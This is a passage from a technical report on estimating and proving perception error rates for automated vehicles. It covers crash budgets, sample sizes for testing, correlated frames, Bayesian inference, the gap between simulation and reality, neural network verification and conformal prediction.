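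The opposite extreme from independence is that all missed frames come from cars that the detector never detects. The case study scored frames one at a time, so its data cannot rule this out. With the same sampling margins, the autonomous vehicle would then crash about every 7 km. Assuming independence raises that distance by a factor of about 700, to 5,000 km.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* came close to this extreme when it applied ISCaP to a camera-based detector. It treated every missed car in the relevant area as a crash and estimated $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ crashes per frame, or about one every 2 km. This bound is safe but far too pessimistic to be useful, because trackers fill in short gaps in detection.

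Oboril and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a simpler formula, which multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a dangerous situation. They estimated that human drivers on German motorways have a serious accident about once in 130,000 hours, and that a miss would be dangerous about 20% of the time. To achieve 100,000 hours between serious accidents, a car could have only one severe miss in 20,000 hours. Their academic test detector had 17 frames with severe misses in 1.4 hours, which implied a serious accident every 25 minutes. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that the formula treats each frame as a new situation, although the 17 frames came from only three events.

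*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. The length of the intervals in which the car failed to detect the other vehicle had a much larger effect on collisions than the overall detection rate. The share of runs without a collision stopped improving once the car detected the other vehicle about 75% of the time.

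Salay and colleagues propose different formulas for typical and unusual cars. For unusual cars, the misperception rate would be close to the share of approaches that involve such a car. This fix is sensible, but it requires a test set with many different vehicles, each recorded over a whole approach. A thousand frames of the same car are good evidence about that car but almost no evidence about how many others the detector always misses.

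### Crashes that fit no pattern

The residual $R$ is hard to estimate because it covers whatever the hazard analysis left out. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. If the patterns include every scenario on the list that a misperception could cause, the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for $R$.

The 0.6% is a share of crashes, so the developers would have to multiply it by a crash rate to get a probability per frame. They would also have to assume, as Salay and colleagues note, that data on human drivers apply to automated cars. That assumption is doubtful. In the San Francisco crash, the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her. Someone reading a list of what human drivers were doing before they crashed would probably not think to look for that.

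The case study covers only one pattern and does not give $R$ a value, so its final result is $R + 2.2 \times 10^{-7}$. A real safety case would need a small numerical value for $R$. If the whole budget is one crash per million kilometres, an $R$ equivalent to one crash per 500,000 km is alone twice the budget.

### A budget for false alarms

The same formula applies to ghosts. The dangerous situation is a vehicle following closely, the error sequence is a ghost that lasts long enough to cause hard braking, and the crash is a rear-end collision. Oboril and colleagues calculated that at 130 km/h, a ghost that causes one second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the following vehicle is less than 20 metres behind. They therefore left ghosts out of their motorway example.

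ISO 21448 gives an example limit for automatic emergency braking, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains in detail. In this example, unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. To find the limit, developers divide the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. If drivers covered 500,000 km per collision (an invented figure), the system could brake unnecessarily at most once every 500,000 km. Developers can tighten this limit with a safety factor and adjust it for collisions that followed justified braking.

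The limit is conservative because most unnecessary braking does not cause a collision. If one false stop in 1,000 did, the car could brake unnecessarily every 500 km and still cause no more than one collision in 500,000 km. Passengers would be unlikely to accept that, so comfort may well require a stricter limit than safety. In another respect the example is too lenient, because it compares the system with all rear-end collisions, including some that emergency braking can't prevent.

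A detector has to meet the limits on false positives and false negatives at the same detection threshold. If no threshold satisfies both limits, driving more slowly helps with both, because the car has more frames in which to detect a person and a false stop is less abrupt for the driver behind.

### Injecting errors to estimate the crash rate

Setting the crash rate to 1 is safe but makes the error limits stricter than necessary, since many dangerous sequences end without a crash. To get a better estimate, Salay and colleagues suggest simulating randomly chosen examples of the situation, adding the error sequence to the perception output, and counting how many runs end in a crash. The 27.3% crash rate in the simulated highway attacks described earlier is an estimate of this kind.

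The simulations by Nascimento and colleagues show that this method is useful but that its results are easy to misread. The simulated car had to cross a road on which five other vehicles had right of way. Injecting missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and injecting phantom vehicles multiplied them by 2.2. The odds without injected errors were only about 0.01, so even with missed detections, well over 90% of runs ended without a collision.

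The software injected each error with a set probability of between 1% and 50%. In half of the test conditions it applied this probability only once per run, so at a setting of 1%, about 99 runs in 100 contained no injected error. The results therefore do not show that a missed vehicle is harmless more than 90% of the time. Calculating the crash rate for the ISCaP formula requires selecting the runs in which the dangerous sequence occurred.

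The odds of a collision also depended heavily on the details of the situation. Errors involving the first crossing vehicle multiplied the odds by about six, while errors involving the third cut them to about a quarter. A 0.29-second delay in the perception output made no significant difference, but a 0.58-second delay tripled the odds. A single crash rate for "crossing a junction" would therefore mean little unless the simulated traffic matched the operational profile. It would also apply only to the planner used in the simulation, which in this study was deliberately simple.

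Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that came and went. This is further evidence that a safety target should limit how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

### Requirements without probabilities

Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* that the latest safety standards for automated driving demand both qualitative and quantitative criteria. The pedestrian-crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues is an example of the qualitative kind, because its detector limits come from a requirement that the vehicle stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.

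Gauerhof and colleagues then derive requirements for the data. For example, the images must show the kinds of crossing found on British roads and include partly hidden pedestrians. The labelled boxes may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A team can write these requirements before it has a detector to test, and a reviewer can question the reason for each one. With ISCaP, a team can work out the budget early, but it can't calculate a crash bound until it has measured miss rates.

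However, these requirements do not specify how often the detector may fail. It must perform as required in all situations within the operational design domain, which no real detector will do. The study also leaves out unnecessary stops and treats anyone within a metre of the crossing as intending to cross. A car could therefore meet every requirement and still stop for people who are only standing near the kerb.

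A numerical requirement, such as the limit of one missed frame in five, can still be ambiguous if it does not state a probability. For example, a detector might miss 5% of frames at random during the 45 frames between 50 and 25 metres from the crossing. If the limit applies to every run of five consecutive frames, this detector exceeds it in about 29% of approaches, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 if the limit applies to the average over all 45 frames.

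On either reading, though, the rule has an advantage over an average miss rate because it applies to each pedestrian separately. A detector that misses the same person in every frame violates it, however well it detects everyone else. A requirement can combine the two methods by keeping the limit for each pedestrian and using the risk budget to set how often the detector may exceed it. For example, it might allow the detector to lose a pedestrian for more than a given number of consecutive frames in at most one approach in ten million. To show that a detector meets this requirement, developers would have to count approaches rather than frames, and they would need a very large number of approaches.

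## Measuring error rates by testing

A limit such as one dangerous run of misses in ten million approaches is only useful if a developer can show that the car meets it. The most direct evidence is a long test without failures. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $N$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. The developer makes $N$ large enough that this chance is at most a small number $\alpha$:

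$$(1-p)^N \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{-\ln\alpha}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}.$$

If a system completes $-\ln(\alpha)/p$ independent encounters without an error, the test supports the claim that its error rate is below $p$, with confidence $1-\alpha$, because a system with an error rate of $p$ or worse would rarely do so. For 95% confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3, so showing an error rate below one in a million takes about 3 million encounters without an error. Showing a rate below one in ten million takes about 30 million, which is 15 million kilometres of driving if each encounter is an approach to a stopped car and one occurs every 500 metres.

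A test planned to allow one error needs 4.7 million encounters instead of 3 million, and one that allows two needs 6.3 million. Good detectors can also fail the test that allows no errors. A detector with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million encounters without an error. To have a 90% chance, its error rate must be about 1/28 of the permitted rate.

### Trillions of labelled frames

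Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, applied this rule to camera-based perception in German traffic. They estimated that a developer would need between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion labelled frames to prove directly that the perception software is safer than human drivers, measured by fatal accidents. Five inputs produce this range.

| Input | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Effect on the range |
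|---|---|---|---|
| Distance human drivers cover per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | 10 times |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | 10 times |
| Confidence | 95% | 99.99% | 3 times |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times safer | 100 times safer | 10 times |
| Share of the permitted risk allotted to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | 5 times |

One frame every 10 metres over 250 million km gives 25 billion frames. Multiplying this by 3 for confidence, 10 for extra safety and 2 for perception's share of the risk gives 1.5 trillion frames.

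The 250 million km figure comes from German road deaths in 2019, and the confidence factor comes from the zero-failure rule. The other inputs are rough assumptions, which the paper labels "ad hoc". Some of them are political choices. If the public accepted cars that were only as safe as human drivers, the lower estimate would fall to 150 billion frames. Measuring injuries instead of deaths would cut the numbers by a factor of about 100. Gottschalk and colleagues included frames without other road users because fatal accidents have happened in situations that a human would have considered harmless.

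The paper assumes that people label the frames by hand, taking 5 to 90 minutes per frame. Labeling would cost 1.16 trillion euros at the lower estimate, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. At the upper estimate, it would cost 518,000 trillion euros according to the paper's table, though the text gives a tenth of that figure.

Automatic labelling has since weakened the argument from cost. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to label a decision as correct or incorrect from what happened next. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre and nothing else changes the outcome, the rest of the recording shows whether that was right. If it intervenes, the recording can't settle the question, because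 a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Someone then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, so labels for false alarms depend on a model of other road users' behaviour.

Even at one cent per frame, labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost 15 billion euros, and a fleet would first have to drive 15 billion km to record them. That distance is realistic in simulation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reported that Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles (16 billion km), compared with just over 20 million miles on public roads. Whether simulated distance can replace real distance depends on how well simulated images reproduce real perception errors. Redundant detectors could also reduce the amount of test data needed, but only if their errors are close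 to independent.

### What a million frames are worth

The zero-failure rule requires independent trials, but consecutive video frames are far from independent. *Pack and Detect* (2018) found that, in 555 videos, the areas containing objects overlapped by 94.4% on average from one frame to the next.

Statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in groups, such as pupils in the same class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the required sample. Dividing the number of observations $k$ by this factor gives the effective sample size:

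$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+\rho\,(m-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Suppose a test set has a million frames, with 30 frames of each pedestrian, and errors on the same pedestrian have a correlation of 0.9. The design effect is $1 + 0.9 \times 29 = 27.1$, so the million frames are worth about 37,000 independent ones. If the detector made no errors, the test would support an error rate below about one in 12,000, not one in 333,000.

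Recording each pedestrian for longer hardly helps. With 300 frames per pedestrian, the test set grows to ten million frames, but the effective sample size rises by less than 200. The *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* had the same problem with people from the same town, and its planners noted that adding groups is more efficient than enlarging them. In a perception test, each pedestrian's frames form a group, so it is more efficient to add pedestrians.

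Detection results for pedestrians on the same drive also tend to be correlated, because those pedestrians share a camera, the weather and a few streets. If the 33,000 pedestrians in this example came from 100 drives, even a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same drive would make them only as informative as about 1,900 independent trials.

False alarms on an empty road can't be grouped by pedestrian, but a similar correction can be made for correlation over time. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) approximates the effective number of independent observations as the total number divided by twice the correlation time, if the correlation decays exponentially. If the correlation time is one second, or 30 frames, an hour of video with 108,000 frames is equivalent to about 1,800 independent frames.

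These corrections depend on the correlation between errors. Developers cannot measure it in a test without errors, so they have to take the value from earlier tests or from a worse detector. Counting each pedestrian as one trial is simpler and safer, and in the first example it gives 33,000 trials instead of 37,000.

Gottschalk and colleagues handled the correlation between frames by spacing them out, assuming that little correlation remains after 10 metres. This is probably too optimistic for some objects. In a real drive at 25 mph, Vassilev and colleagues found that five detectors missed the same stop sign over a distance of 20 metres.

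### Matching the test to real use

An average error rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it misses 5.5%. If nine out of ten pedestrians in real use appear by day, the true rate is 1.9%, but for a delivery robot that works only at night it is 10%. The test set therefore has to match the operational profile. Many datasets do not, because developers, as Dong and colleagues point out, usually balance their training data so that the model performs well in every category.

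If the developers know how often each situation occurs, they can correct an unbalanced test by weighting the results. In this example, they would weight the daytime result by 0.9 and the night result by 0.1. This works only for situations that they have identified and that appear often enough in the test.

Following the profile, however, leaves very few examples of rare groups. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses 40% of wheelchair users and 1% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is 1.04%, which would look like normal variation around 1%. A representative test of 1,000 pedestrians has a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users.

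To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of wheelchair users, a developer must test it on 59 of them without a miss. A random sample would need about 59,000 pedestrians to include that many. It is much cheaper to record wheelchair users on purpose, report their miss rate separately, and give them their true weight in the overall average. The separate rate matters even if the group adds little to the total risk, because without it a car could meet its safety target while being 40 times more likely to miss some people than others.

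### Retraining and testing again

A test set also loses value when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a team puts 20 versions of a detector through the clean test, each with an error rate exactly at the limit and therefore a 5% chance of passing. Even with fresh data each time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the team would probably present that one as the finished product.

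If the team keeps testing on the same images, it can also fit the detector to them, even without training on them. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 test pedestrians. The engineers study those misses, collect similar training images and retrain until it misses ten. The measured miss rate is now 1%, but the rate on new pedestrians might still be 3%, because the team worked on the weaknesses that this test set happened to reveal.

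The safest remedy is to keep a sealed test set and use it once. If the team expects to need several attempts, it can divide $\alpha$ by the number of attempts. For twenty attempts at an overall 95% confidence, the factor $-\ln(0.05/20)$ is about 6 instead of 3, so the test needs 6 million error-free encounters instead of 3 million. This increase is modest, but the calculation is valid only if the team learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Engineers will want to see the images that the detector got wrong, and once they have, those images belong in the development data and the team needs new ones for the next test.

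### Combining many small estimates

Ordinary testing checks individual images and does not examine what happens close to them. A detector may recognise an oil barrel in one image and fail after a slight change to the pixels. Dong and colleagues developed a reliability model that includes such nearby inputs. It estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

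The model divides all possible inputs into $m$ small cells. $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input during operation falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the classifier's error rate in that cell.

Dong and colleagues first demonstrate the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. If the points stood for red and green traffic lights, mistaking red for green would be dangerous, while mistaking green for red would mostly be a nuisance. The model can count the two errors separately, though the demonstration combines them.

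They divide the square into cells with sides of 0.004, slightly less than the smallest distance between any two points of different classes, 0.004013. This gives 250 × 250 cells, each of which should contain only one class. To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell during use, they replace every recorded point with a small smooth hump and add up the humps. Cells near many recorded points get a higher probability than remote ones.

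They then estimate the error rate inside each cell by classifying random points from it and comparing the results with the cell's true class. They take the true class from the labelled data in the cell or, if the cell is empty, from a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions. To be cautious, they assign an error rate of 1 to any cell with conflicting labels. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products and calculate an upper confidence bound from the uncertainty in both estimates.

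The estimated error rate was 0.49%. This was higher than the unweighted average over all cells, 0.30%, because errors were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. The classifier got 1.8% of an ordinary test set wrong, well above both figures. The majority vote may explain part of the gap. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote gives the cell the wrong class and its estimated error rate is zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption wherever such regions exist, and suggest asking people to label them.

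Camera images make the method much harder to apply. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and dividing each into ten intervals would give $10^{196{,}608}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into eight numbers, which they use to estimate how common different images are. They then test a random sample of cells, each containing an existing image and versions of it with small pixel changes, and take a weighted average of the results.

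The team tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its detector has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. Misclassifying one could make the vehicle come too close to the equipment. The estimated error rate stabilised as the team tested more cells, and it was lower for a detector trained on deliberately altered images (adversarial training). The team could not say whether either detector was good enough, because it lacked records of how often human divers and remote operators make mistakes in the same work.

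The second case study used a real four-wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall, even if it handles small changes to familiar images better.

The model is most useful for making assumptions visible. It depends on a dataset that reflects real use, independent estimates for the cells, and inputs spread evenly within each cell. A reviewer can question each of these assumptions, which is harder with an accuracy figure alone. But small pixel changes are a poor substitute for muddy water or low sun, and in the underwater study the team removed images that contained more than one object. The model also covers only classification, and Dong and colleagues leave errors of position, timing and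 tracking to future work.

### What prior evidence can add

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting from a prior distribution, which describes how probable each error rate seemed beforehand, and updating it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for an error rate around one in a million, and when the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

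Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering goal. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures, Zhao and colleagues obtain

$$P(\text{rate} \le p) \ge \frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n},$$

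where $p$ is the limit to prove, $\epsilon$ is the stricter engineering goal, $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal, and $n$ is the number of clean trials.

Their example is a car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million. For a pedestrian detector allowed one miss in a million encounters, the same formula requires about 750,000 encounters without a miss at 90% prior confidence and 5.2 million at 10%.

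The reduction in testing is real, but the 90% confidence needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable for a whole car, but it is much harder to see what would justify 90% confidence that a neural network alone is 100 times better than required.

The method can also count evidence from an old software version toward a new one, though this may help less than a developer would hope. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor had strong prior confidence that the old version met its engineering goal but has only a doubtful comparison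 to support the new one.

Salako and Muhammad extended the method to count false positives and false negatives separately. This makes no difference while the test runs without errors, but it can make a very large difference after a single failure. An assessor's evidence may limit only the total error rate, which leaves open the possibility that a good monitor's only errors are false alarms. One miss then suggests that the monitor is not a good one, and in the worst case no amount of further error-free operation restores 95% confidence.

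Confidence can recover after a failure if the assessor has evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of error. In one example, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean classifications. It then needs roughly 10 trillion more to restore confidence, about 1,000 times as many as a calculation that ignores the type of failure would suggest. A log that records failures but not their type can therefore lead to far too much confidence, even with a method designed to be cautious.

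Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming tests are independent can make conclusions extremely optimistic. In a later example by Salako and Muhammad, where the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence first rises with the number of failure-free trials and then falls towards zero, because a very long failure-free run may only mean that easy conditions, such as quiet roads, have persisted.

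### Do simulated errors match real ones?

Simulation can supply millions of encounters with pedestrians in any mix of weather and clothing, with perfect labels because the software placed every pedestrian. But if the simulated world is easier than the real one, the detector will pass tests it would fail on the road, and if it is harder, engineers will waste time fixing failures that never happen in reality.

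Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real tests. Earlier experiments had found that only some failures from simulation may recur on the physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Of the studies reviewed, 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Even these may not establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test's result. A simulator with more realistic images may therefore be no better at predicting which pedestrians a detector will miss.

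Perception is probably the hardest part to simulate. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough to test planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, which depends on materials, reflections and sensor behaviour. In 2021, Hoss and colleagues considered real-world tests essential because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are difficult to reproduce.

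*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that, to judge whether a test in simulated rain is usable, testers should check the rain's stated intensity, whether the rain physically resembles real rain, and whether it degrades perception in the same way.

Developers can check a simulator by recreating real recordings in it and running the same detector on both versions. Matching miss rates are not enough. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the recordings and 50 of their 1,000 simulated copies, but only ten pedestrians are missed in both. The simulator gives the right average for these conditions but fails to reproduce 40 of the 50 real misses. If the developers then changed the mix of pedestrians or the weather, they would have little reason to trust the new simulated average.

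For very low error rates, validating the simulator becomes as hard as testing the car. Suppose the detector always fails when it meets a certain effect, such as an unusual reflection from a wet road, and the simulator does not reproduce that effect. If the effect occurs in one real encounter in 100,000, three million simulated encounters without an error would suggest an error rate below one in a million, when the true rate is at least ten times that. To show directly that such effects occur in fewer than one encounter in a million, developers would need about 3 million real encounters, as many as they would need to test the car without the simulator.

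Simulation is much more convincing when it exposes a failure than when it finds none. Engineers can recreate a simulated failure on a test track and find out within a day or so whether it is real, but they have no comparable check for a simulated test in which nothing went wrong.

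## What formal proof and conformal prediction can guarantee

A test only shows how a detector handled the images in it, and the sampling bounds need millions of trials to support a very low error rate. Two other methods can provide guarantees. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a defined set, including untested ones. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a score cut-off with a guaranteed average error rate, whatever network produced the scores.

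### Proving that small changes make no difference

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines the verification problem as deciding whether

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the network, $P$ is a condition on the input and $Q$ is a condition on the output. A verifier tries to prove the statement or to find a counterexample, an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$.

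For image networks, the usual property is local robustness, which means that if every pixel stays within $\epsilon$ of its value in a given image ($P$), the network's answer stays the same ($Q$). Checking every permitted image individually is infeasible. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers, and even if each could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be about $10^{3870}$ images to check.

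Verifiers calculate bounds instead. Suppose a small network takes two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.2, and each may change by up to 0.1. The first layer computes $a = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ and $b = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 0.7)$, and the network reports a pedestrian if $a - b$ is positive. Over the permitted range, $a$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and $b$ between 0 and 0.3. The output is therefore at least $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, but this bound is too low to prove that the network always reports the pedestrian.

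This bound is too pessimistic, because no single image gives both the lowest $a$ and the highest $b$. The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If the second unit is inactive, $b$ is 0 and the output is at least 0.2. If it is active, $x_1$ cancels out and the output is $0.7 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. The output is positive in both cases, so the network reports a pedestrian for every permitted change.

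The first step is called bound propagation, and the second is called branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier may run out of time before proving a true property.

### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares the leading tools. The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the largest in 2026 was the same size. The winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows the winning tool's results on four sets of image problems.

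| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 138 million parameters | The class stays the same when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still reports the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifiers of indoor objects | The class stays the same when the camera moves or turns very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
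| Traffic-sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million parameters | The class stays the same when pixels change slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tool proved every property of the largest network but none for the much smaller traffic-sign classifiers, so size is not the only obstacle to proof. The 36 refutations are also useful, because each includes an image that the network gets wrong.

The detector property is the closest to what a car needs, because it rules out missed detections on images close to a given one. But it applies to the network's raw output, so the proof doesn't cover non-maximum suppression, a later step that can delete the box around a real person.

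The permitted changes are also tiny. In the indoor problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre either way. The car in the crossing example travels 56 centimetres between frames, and covering that distance with proofs of this range would take about 28,000 of them for a single scene.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this may reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% stayed correct when each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A detector that lost this much accuracy would be a poor choice for a car, even if its robustness were easier to prove.

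Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. The organisers want tools to eventually output their proofs, which would let a reviewer check a result without trusting the verifier.

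### No formula for a pedestrian

A network can be locally robust even when its original answer is wrong. If it misses a pedestrian in one image, a verifier may well prove that it also misses her in every nearby image.

An engineer would rather prove that the network detects a pedestrian whenever one is present. The output condition is easy to write, but the input condition would have to specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody can do. Such a specification would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and could replace the network.

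*Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that most desirable properties of perception systems cannot be formally specified. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) makes a similar point to explain why researchers mostly fall back on properties such as local robustness.

The problem doesn't arise when the inputs already have a physical meaning. One set of competition problems involves networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can express a condition like "the other aircraft is close and straight ahead" as limits on a few numbers. In 2026, the best tools settled all 186 of these problems.

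*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network as the missing definition. To check that a driving network slows down for stop signs, engineers train another network to recognise them, then try to prove that the driving network slows down whenever the other network reports a sign. The paper advises training the two on different data to avoid systematic errors. If both networks miss the same sign, as the five detectors tested by Vassilev and colleagues did, the property still holds even though the car doesn't slow down.

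*Generate and Verify* instead uses a network that generates images from a short description of the scene, so the verifier reasons about the description rather than the pixels. A set of problems in the 2026 competition works in a similar way. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and another estimates the distance from the image. The best tools proved that the estimate stays within its limits in eight of 21 problems and disproved it in 12. An error in either network may cause the property to fail. A proof covers only images that the first network can generate, so it does not apply to fog if that network never generates a vehicle in fog.

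### Choosing a cut-off from 999 examples

Conformal prediction needs no definition of a pedestrian, only labelled examples. The standard version has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. Give each one an error score that is higher the worse the network did.
3. Sort the scores and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the cut-off, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate.
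4. In use, output every answer whose error score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a team wants a detector to miss at most 1% of pedestrians and has 999 held-out examples. For each example, the error score is 1 minus the detector's confidence in its best box for the pedestrian. The cut-off is the 990th smallest score, because $(999 + 1) \times 0.99 = 990$. If that score is 0.93, the team sets the detector to report every box with a confidence of at least 0.07.

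The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the other 999, her score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses her only if her score takes one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 1%. The argument assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them would be equally likely, but it doesn't need the confidence scores to be accurate probabilities.

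The calculation doesn't account for false alarms, and a threshold of 0.07 may cause a great many of them. If the detector produces no box at all for ten or more of the 999 pedestrians, the 990th smallest score is infinite and no threshold works.

The 1% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a team has only one. Its threshold has about a 46% chance of missing more than 1% of pedestrians, and a 5% chance of missing more than about 1.6%. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the team would need to use the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th.

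Conformal prediction needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples for a target miss rate of $\alpha$, so a target of one miss in ten million encounters would take almost ten million examples.

### Railway signals in France

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied the method to detecting railway signals. They labelled the signals by hand in 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines. They tried to meet a 10% error target by enlarging the detectors' boxes to cover the labelled ones.

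They first considered only signals that a detector had found. They then considered every signal in an image, using conformal risk control, which replaces the yes-or-no error with a loss such as the share of signals not fully covered. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration images when the margin around each box is $\lambda$, the method uses the smallest margin for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

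With 1,000 calibration images, their average loss must be at most 9.91%. The table shows roughly how many times wider and taller the boxes became when the margin was a fixed number of pixels.

| Detector | Found signals only | All signals, fully covered | All signals, share of area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | Impossible | Impossible |
| DETR-ResNet50 | 1.81 | Impossible | Impossible |
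| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on railway images | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR-ResNet50, retrained on railway images | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

The retrained YOLOv5m looks best in the first column because it reported few boxes and placed them accurately. When missed signals are counted, its boxes must be 13 times as wide and high, which makes them nearly useless for locating a signal. For two detectors no margin was large enough, because enlarging boxes cannot help in images where the detector reported no boxes.

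Andéol and colleagues kept the detection threshold at 0.3. A lower threshold would have given them more boxes to enlarge. They cite a method that also calibrates the confidence scores, but it produces more and larger boxes.

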